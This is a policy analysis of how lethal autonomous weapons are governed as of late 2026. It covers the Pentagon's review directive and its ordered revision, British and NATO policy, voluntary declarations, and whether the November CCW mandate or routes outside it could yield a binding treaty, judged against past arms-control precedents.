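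Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part at both stages, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Lawyers complete a preliminary review for the first approval and a full one for the second. If a later change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment takes the weapon outside what the officials approved, it needs both approvals again.

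Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, but they still need testing and legal review. The exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against objects, such as a gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles. A gun that automatically fired at people approaching a base would need senior review. So would a new munition that searched for enemy radars, or a drone that searched for and attacked infantry, but the officials could approve either one. The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

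The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". A waiver makes sense if troops need a new defence within weeks, but the exception makes the review easiest to avoid in wartime, when the pressure to deploy an unready weapon is greatest.

The Pentagon's directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, although an official there told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the directive, one "has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version had no such requirement, and the 2023 version has none either. The directive's purpose is to set out how the military can obtain approval for weapons that attack without further human input. The Pentagon may still keep a person involved in every attack in practice.

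Little is public about how the review works in practice. Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that about a decade after the first directive, no part of the Pentagon had triggered the full process. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons after the 2023 update. The public therefore cannot know whether officials have since approved or rejected any weapon, or waived the review for one.

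The directive has nevertheless influenced the talks in Geneva. The September elements distinguish a specific group of targets from a general class almost exactly as the directive does. On other points, the United States asks more of itself than it would accept in the UN text. The directive calls for reliable and traceable AI, ethical principles and new reviews of modified weapons, all of which are missing from the elements.

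### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, during the expert group's last session. IANS reported that the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, and none appears to have been published by early December. An internal version may exist, because the memorandum required the Pentagon to issue an update but not to publish it.

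The memorandum is ambiguous about what the revision should do. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and says earlier administrations imposed too much bureaucracy. But it also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines all four terms. Controllability, for instance, means being able to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. The Pentagon could satisfy both demands by speeding up the paperwork and keeping the tests, or it could shorten the tests.

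Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians (Gallego, 2026). He added that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, hoping that country's government would close American bases or restrict flights.

Others wanted the revision to broaden the policy. CSIS proposed extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. This would close a gap if such software began to order attacks without a person's approval. A program that only recommends targets would still fall outside the definition, so the change would not bring the reported use of Claude in Iran under the senior review.

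Congress could make some of these safeguards harder to remove. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the existing review process into law, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision and intervention and to record how they selected targets, and it would require the Pentagon to track failures and near misses. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate text's final passage uncertain. The Pentagon's testing office, which would check the weapons, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

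Until early 2026, suppliers also imposed some limits through their contracts. In January Hegseth ordered that companies accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions. The June memorandum goes further, requiring the government to ensure that no company can disable or restrict AI that a military mission depends on. There is a good argument that elected governments should set such limits instead of companies, but if they do, the government's own rules matter more, and those were under revision.

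### Britain and other military powers

British policy uses language closer to that of treaty supporters. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes it as aiming for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". The defence ministry's detailed AI rules from November 2024 call for appropriate human oversight.

The British and American standards are probably closer in practice than their wording suggests. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI accepts that people can control a weapon by setting its operating limits in advance, as well as by supervising it during an attack. Neither country therefore requires a person to approve each target. The main difference is that the American directive names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon and lists what they must check.

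NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility in the principles it revised in July 2024. These principles are broad enough to cover both approaches. Neither Russia nor China appears to have published an approval procedure as detailed as the American one, so it is even harder to know what their armies require before fielding such a weapon.

### Voluntary declarations on military AI

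Governments have also made joint promises outside the CCW. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but not Russia or China. The endorsing states promised to review the legality of military AI, test it throughout its life, train the people who use it, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. They also promised to build in safeguards, such as a way to deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. Much of this repeats the American directive in more general terms.

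A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain has produced several declarations. About sixty countries endorsed the one from Seoul in September 2024, including the United States but not China. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the resulting text, including Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine but not the United States or China. Those 35 countries affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. They also asked governments to share information about their national oversight where this is consistent with national security.

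The two declarations had different texts, so the lower number is not proof that 25 governments changed their minds about responsible use. The United States stopped supporting the series without breaking any legal commitment, which shows how easily a major power can withdraw.

### Whether such measures are enough

These measures already exist and can affect weapons while engineers are still designing them, which is the best reason to rely on them. A rule about testing or controls can prevent an accident that people could only condemn afterwards under a general duty to spare civilians. Armies also have their own reason to follow such rules, because a weapon that behaves unpredictably may kill the soldiers who launched it. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the revision, because he trusts the military to put reliability first, though he still wanted Congress to protect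 human judgement by law.

This self-interest protects some people better than others. An army has strong reason to stop a drone from attacking its own troops, but may have less reason to stop it from attacking an enemy soldier who is surrendering. Commanders may also accept more risk to civilians when they are losing. Under the directive, reducing the danger of unintended attacks means lowering it to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and the Pentagon decides what is acceptable.

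Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, although it accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a policy. The events of 2026 strengthen the criticism. A president needed only one paragraph to order a revision of the most detailed national policy, and six months later nobody outside the government knew what the revision had produced. Other countries had no right to be consulted, and no court or treaty body could require the Pentagon to keep the old safeguards.

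National policies also bind only the governments that write them. If Russia uses the V2U as Ukraine describes, the American directive does nothing to prevent it, and Russia's use may pressure Washington to loosen its own rules. CSIS argues that indefinite caution carries its own risk, because Russia learns from every engagement. It proposes that the United States experiment in its own training exercises, where engineers could find mistakes without endangering civilians.

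Governments could make the present arrangements more credible before 2028. They could publish their review procedures, disclose how many autonomous weapons they have approved or rejected, and report serious failures, while keeping technical details secret. An obvious first step for the United States would be to publish the revised directive, since it has proposed that states share such information.

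## Whether the process can end in binding law

Most CCW members want a treaty, in large part because governments can abandon national policies and voluntary declarations whenever they choose. Governments and campaigners disagree about whether the November agreement can lead to a treaty. One way to test their claims is to look at earlier attempts to ban or restrict particular weapons, inside and outside the convention.

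### Verdicts on the agreement

The Swiss government has defended the agreement most fully. Switzerland presided over the conference and helped write the compromise, so it had reason to present the result favourably. Its foreign ministry said the result showed that progress was still possible despite geopolitical tensions, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). The ministry called the agreement a first response to what many states and their publics expect, but acknowledged that the main work, writing the instrument, still lay ahead. Thöni told reporters that diplomacy could "still deliver concrete results" in a deeply divided world, Chronicle.lu reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, says a binding instrument remains possible.

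Humanitarian organisations were much more critical. The ICRC (2026) renewed its call for binding rules on the day the talks ended. Human Rights Watch found the result "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Before the conference, the group had warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failing to act decisively would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". JURIST reported that Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate was diluted and delays a ban on weapons that target people.

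In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, called the outcome "an empty agreement" with "no meaningful solution in sight" and urged dissatisfied governments to take the issue to another assembly.

These judgements differ partly because they rest on different comparisons. Switzerland compared the agreement with having no mandate at all, which was a real possibility on the last night. The critics compared it with the treaty by 2026 that Guterres and the Red Cross had asked for. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres, in a video message to the conference, urged delegates to move towards negotiating binding law with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates missed the 2026 deadline and did not promise to meet a later one. Tegmark goes too far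 when he says states agreed just to talk. The expert group has to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, although one country can stop it from doing either.

Neither the United States nor Russia appears to have commented publicly on the outcome, so their intentions for 2028 have to be inferred from their earlier actions. Both resisted a treaty, and two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a protocol. The diplomats were anonymous, but their account fits what Turkey, Israel and Britain said in September. If it is accurate, Russia dropping its opposition would not be enough to produce a treaty, because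 several governments that had let Russia object for them would then have to object themselves or give way.

According to a Brazilian diplomat cited by Stanciuc, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the final hours because they were afraid of leaving with nothing. This differs from 1996 and 2006, when governments unhappy with the CCW could take negotiations elsewhere.

### Lasers and explosive remnants: protocols made in the CCW

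Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject of blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the ICRC then held several meetings of experts. Official talks began only in 1994, when government experts were preparing the first Review Conference. Their main job was to revise the protocol on mines, and they had no separate mandate for lasers, but they could also discuss proposals for new protocols. States adopted the ban in October 1995, less than two years after the official talks began.

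The United States had been developing laser weapons and had resisted a ban. The decisive change came in September 1995, when the Pentagon renounced lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The protocol was also narrow. It prohibits the use and transfer of those weapons, which few armies wanted, but does not cover the lasers armies relied on, including those that guide bombs, measure distances or disable an enemy's optical equipment, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident.

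Negotiators could similarly ban a type of autonomous weapon that hardly any army wants, such as one that rewrites its own list of targets during an attack, and leave the rest to softer rules. Such a ban might win consensus, and it would be useful if armies later came to want these weapons. But it would not cover drones that search for infantry, which armies have strong reasons to want and most treaty supporters are trying to prohibit.

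The talks on explosive remnants of war are a closer procedural match. The 2001 Review Conference set up an expert group on the shells, bombs and other munitions left after a war. In December 2002, after a year of discussion, states told the group to "negotiate an instrument on post-conflict remedial measures of a generic nature". The wording left open whether the instrument would be binding, but states adopted it as the legally binding Protocol V in November 2003. The United States, Russia and China all joined later.

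An open-ended mandate for an "instrument" has led to binding law before, but the result, Protocol V, restricts no weapon, so a military power could accept it without changing how it fights. It requires each party to clear explosive remnants from the territory it controls after the fighting, record what it fired, and help others with clearance. Phrases such as "where feasible" soften many of these duties.

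Protocol V is also a precedent for the French idea of a hybrid. Its articles are binding, but its technical annex contains best practices that parties follow voluntarily. A protocol on autonomous weapons could put the prohibitions and the basic duty of human control in its articles, and the advice on testing, training and software in an annex. This would suit a government that objects to binding technical rules, but not one that objects to any new obligation.

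A parallel negotiation on anti-vehicle mines is more discouraging. The 2001 conference also asked the expert group to address these mines, which the 1997 landmine treaty does not cover. Supporters wanted the mines to be detectable and to stop working after a time. Russia and several others would not accept such limits on a weapon they planned to use, and the effort collapsed in 2006. The United States and a group of like-minded countries then made their own declarations of what they would do. The convention that had produced binding rules on cleaning up after a war could not produce them for a weapon that armies still valued.

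### Landmines and cluster munitions: treaties made elsewhere

In May 1996, after more than two years of talks, CCW members strengthened the protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October Canada hosted about fifty governments that favoured a ban. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them to return and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Austria wrote a draft, and the participants finished the text in Oslo in September 1997.

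The rules in Oslo allowed a two-thirds majority to settle disputes. The United States asked for several changes, including an exception for the Korean peninsula. The other delegations refused, so the United States, whose membership would have been very important, stayed out of the treaty. Russia and China stayed out too. If the talks had been held in the CCW, American objections would have weakened the text or stopped it. In December 1997, fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 states signed the treaty.

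Landmines suited such a campaign unusually well. They injured or killed thousands of civilians a year, often long after a war, and the cause was obvious. Many armies had also concluded that they could manage without mines. Autonomous weapons do not yet have either feature, because the evidence of harm is disputed and the war in Ukraine has made the weapons more attractive to armies.

Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, had more military value than anti-personnel mines. At the Review Conference of November 2006, states failed to agree to negotiate on them, and Norway announced as the conference closed that it would start talks elsewhere. The following February, 46 governments meeting in Oslo committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. More than a hundred governments adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008. Britain had wanted to keep some of its cluster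 munitions, but its prime minister, Gordon Brown, gave them up during the Dublin conference.

The Norwegian initiative seems to have prompted the CCW to act. In November 2007 members that had refused to negotiate a year earlier told their expert group to "negotiate a proposal" on the humanitarian impact of cluster munitions. The talks lasted four years. The final draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed most newer ones under certain conditions. The United States supported it, arguing that it would cover large stockpiles belonging to countries outside the 2008 treaty. About fifty states rejected it in November 2011 because it would have legitimized weapons that most of them had just prohibited.

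In that case, the states that wanted strict rules used the veto, which they could risk because they already had a treaty. The states that wanted strict rules in November 2026 had no such treaty, and they did not block the weaker text.

| Case | Mandate | Time taken | Result | United States, Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | None of their own; part of preparing a Review Conference | Under two years of official talks | CCW protocol, 1995 | All joined |
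| Explosive remnants of war | "Negotiate an instrument" | One year of discussion, one of negotiation | CCW protocol, 2003 | All joined |
| Anti-personnel mines | Canada's invitation, after the CCW declined to ban them | Fourteen months | Separate treaty, 1997 | All stayed out |
| Cluster munitions, outside the CCW | Declaration by 46 states | Fifteen months to an agreed text | Separate treaty, 2008 | All stayed out |
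| Cluster munitions, in the CCW | "Negotiate a proposal" | Four years | No protocol, 2011 | Took part; the United States backed the final draft |
| Autonomous weapons | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Two years planned | Open | All accepted the mandate |

The wording of a mandate has been a poor predictor of the result. States banned blinding lasers without a specific mandate, while four years of official negotiations on cluster munitions produced no agreement. Treaty supporters who fought for the word "negotiate" until 3:30 a.m. may therefore have lost less than they thought. In each successful CCW case, the major military powers found the rules acceptable, either because they did not want the weapon or because the rules did not restrict any weapon.

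Autonomous weapons currently fail both tests, at least for the stricter prohibitions, so a protocol banning weapons that target people seems very unlikely by 2028. A more limited protocol is more plausible. It might forbid weapons that cannot be used lawfully, require some human judgement, and put everything else in a voluntary annex. The United States would have to drop its insistence on a non-binding text, and Russia would have to accept that a treaty can restate existing law without adding much to it, but neither country has hinted that it will do so.

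### The case for staying in the CCW

Supporters of the CCW argue that an agreement is most valuable when it includes the countries that build the weapons. Reto Wollenmann of the Swiss foreign ministry made this case to WOZ, which adds that the United States has left the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council but still takes part in the CCW. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross described the Review Conference as "the clearest path available", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026).

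The argument for negotiating within the CCW is weaker if the goal is binding law. A CCW protocol binds only the states that consent to it, so the United States and Russia could help write one and then decline to join, just as they could decline to join a treaty made elsewhere. Negotiating in the CCW does give them influence over the text, which can make them more willing to accept it but can also leave it with little substance.

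Remaining in the talks still has some practical benefits. The definition agreed in September exists because American and Russian lawyers argued over it, and their armies may use it in manuals even if the talks produce no protocol. Governments that leave too early could lose that shared definition.

### A mandate from the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by vote. It could pass a resolution that convenes a treaty conference, sets its dates and lets a majority settle disagreements over the text. All 193 UN members could take part, including Iran, which exports military drones and does not belong to the CCW. The resolution could also let the conference cover topics outside the expert group's scope, such as police use and human rights law.

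A General Assembly vote has already led to a binding treaty on nuclear weapons, a far more sensitive subject. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35 to start negotiations on a ban, and 122 states adopted the treaty the following July. It has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

Supporters of resolutions on autonomous weapons have so far preferred large majorities to strong texts. The resolution of December 2024 passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. It set up informal consultations in New York. Human Rights Watch's *killer robots un vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) explains that it did not authorise treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, "vigorously opposed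 doing so". But the United States had no veto in the Assembly, so the sponsors could have asked for a treaty conference and accepted a smaller majority.

The UN General Assembly's resolution a year later, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), was just as cautious. It passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots regretted that it only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" and did not require another round of consultations. The campaign saw it as an attempt to support the expert group without prejudging its work.

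There were sensible reasons for restraint in 2024, when the group was still writing its elements and the United States was still voting in favour. The group has since finished the elements, and the United States voted against the resolutions of 2025 and October 2026. But the new mandate gives cautious governments a new reason to wait, since they can say New York should not interfere before the group reports in 2028.

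A resolution that launched treaty talks would also attract fewer votes. In 2024 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained on a text that only created consultations, as did China, India and Israel. Abstentions halved the next year, but governments that fear a Russian attack may still hesitate to give up a weapon that could help them resist it. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 supporters of binding law. If they all voted for a conference, the resolution would pass easily, but some would probably face strong pressure from Washington to abstain.

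The General Assembly could also adopt a treaty after the expert group failed to reach consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that required consensus. Supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. If the expert group had a nearly complete draft in 2028 and one or two countries blocked it, supporters could try the same. This would keep the benefits of drafting with the major powers and remove their veto over the result. It would work less well if negotiators had already dropped the draft's main provisions in search of consensus, or if half a dozen military powers objected.

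Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian disarmament diplomat, has long favoured using both the expert group and the Assembly. He said in Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that the group should move to treaty negotiations as soon as possible, but that governments "also need to generate momentum" elsewhere, including in the Assembly.

### A conference of willing states

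Governments can make a treaty without a UN resolution. One of them can invite the others, circulate a draft and set a date, as Canada and Norway did. This is usually the fastest route, because the participants already share a goal. The organisers also set the rules, so they can require states to endorse that goal before taking part and let a majority settle the text.

Costa Rica, Austria and Norway are possible hosts. Costa Rica held a regional conference in 2023, and Austria held a larger one in Vienna in April 2024. Norway, which led the process on cluster munitions, told the First Committee in October 2026 that it wanted "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations", as Løvold reported. For a draft, governments could start from the fuller version of the elements that the expert group discussed before its last week.

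No government has been willing to be the first to start negotiations outside the CCW. Before the 2021 Review Conference, Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* argued that the CCW had to move directly to negotiations or states would "need to begin that process independently". The conference did not move to negotiations, and no state began an independent process. In 2026 the same thing happened in a slightly milder form. Each time supporters threaten to leave and then stay, opponents have less reason to make concessions to keep them.

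Such a treaty may struggle to attract states that joined earlier ones. Britain, France, Germany and Japan all joined the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, although the United States did not. If the accounts of November are right, Britain and Japan now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons, and France and Germany want something looser than a protocol. Brown's reversal in Dublin shows that such positions can change quickly once a conference is under way and voters are watching. But the cluster munitions Britain gave up in 2008 had a declining reputation, while autonomous weapons are among the weapons its army most wants to buy more of.

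### Whether a treaty matters without the major powers

Advocates of an outside treaty argue that it would influence countries that never signed it. The mine treaty is their best evidence. Its members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries that produce them has fallen from about fifty to roughly a dozen. The legal trade has almost disappeared. In the United States, which had not joined the ban on cluster munitions, the last company making them, Textron, said in 2016 that it would stop. Investors and foreign customers had become wary of the product.

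A treaty also affects alliances. If most of NATO had banned drones that hunt people, American commanders planning a joint operation would have to consider whether their allies could take part, provide bases or share intelligence. The cluster munitions treaty lets members fight alongside countries that still use the weapons, but forbids members to request the use of cluster munitions when they alone control the choice of munitions. A treaty on autonomous weapons would need a similar provision to attract American allies, and that would weaken it somewhat.

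Opponents answer that stigma fails when states feel most threatened. Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their current war, and the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty because they wanted the option of mining their borders with Russia or its ally Belarus. Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. To join a treaty on autonomous weapons, the same countries would have to give up weapons that are probably more useful to them than mines.

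Limits on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify than the ban on mines. Inspectors can count mines and watch them being blown up. A drone that attacks only on a pilot's command may look identical to one that chooses its own targets, and a software update can quickly turn one into the other. Treaty members would find it hard to prove that they had complied or that a neighbour had not. Pressure on suppliers would have less effect too, because autonomous weapons use cameras and processors from the civilian market, whereas landmines have no civilian use.

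An outside treaty would still have some use despite these objections. It would bind the countries that joined, which could include many that will want to buy autonomous weapons in the next decade, and it could keep the weapons out of their police forces. It would also give courts, military lawyers and journalists a clear standard for judging anyone's attacks. But the main danger supporters describe comes from armies such as those of Russia, the United States and Israel, and a treaty would restrain those armies only indirectly and perhaps slowly. Supporters who promise more are relying on the example of the landmine campaign, which succeeded with a weapon that armies were already half ready to abandon.

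The strongest argument for negotiating outside the CCW may be the effect on talks within it. States agreed to negotiate on cluster munitions in the CCW only after Norway had started its own process. A credible plan for a conference in 2028 or 2029 would give the United States and Russia a choice between a modest protocol they had helped to write and a stricter treaty written without them. They might still prefer to ignore the treaty, as they did with the mine ban treaty, but at present they can block a protocol with almost no consequences.

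### Moves since 21 November

By early December no government appeared to have announced a treaty conference or proposed a General Assembly mandate. The calls to leave the CCW have come from outside government, including from Tegmark and Løvold. Løvold quoted Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, as saying the outcome "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework". Some former military officials also told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a new process.

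Autonomous weapons came up at the UN Security Council on 24 November, during a debate on technology and conflict. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argued that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control (ICRC, 2026). Moving the process to the Council would not stop the United States and Russia from blocking a binding agreement, because both have a veto there as well.

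The General Assembly's October resolution leaves the work with the CCW, so it does not open another route either. The First Committee next meets in October 2027, after both of that year's expert group sessions. If the sessions have gone badly, treaty supporters can use that regular meeting to ask for a vote on a conference, a year before the group is due to report.
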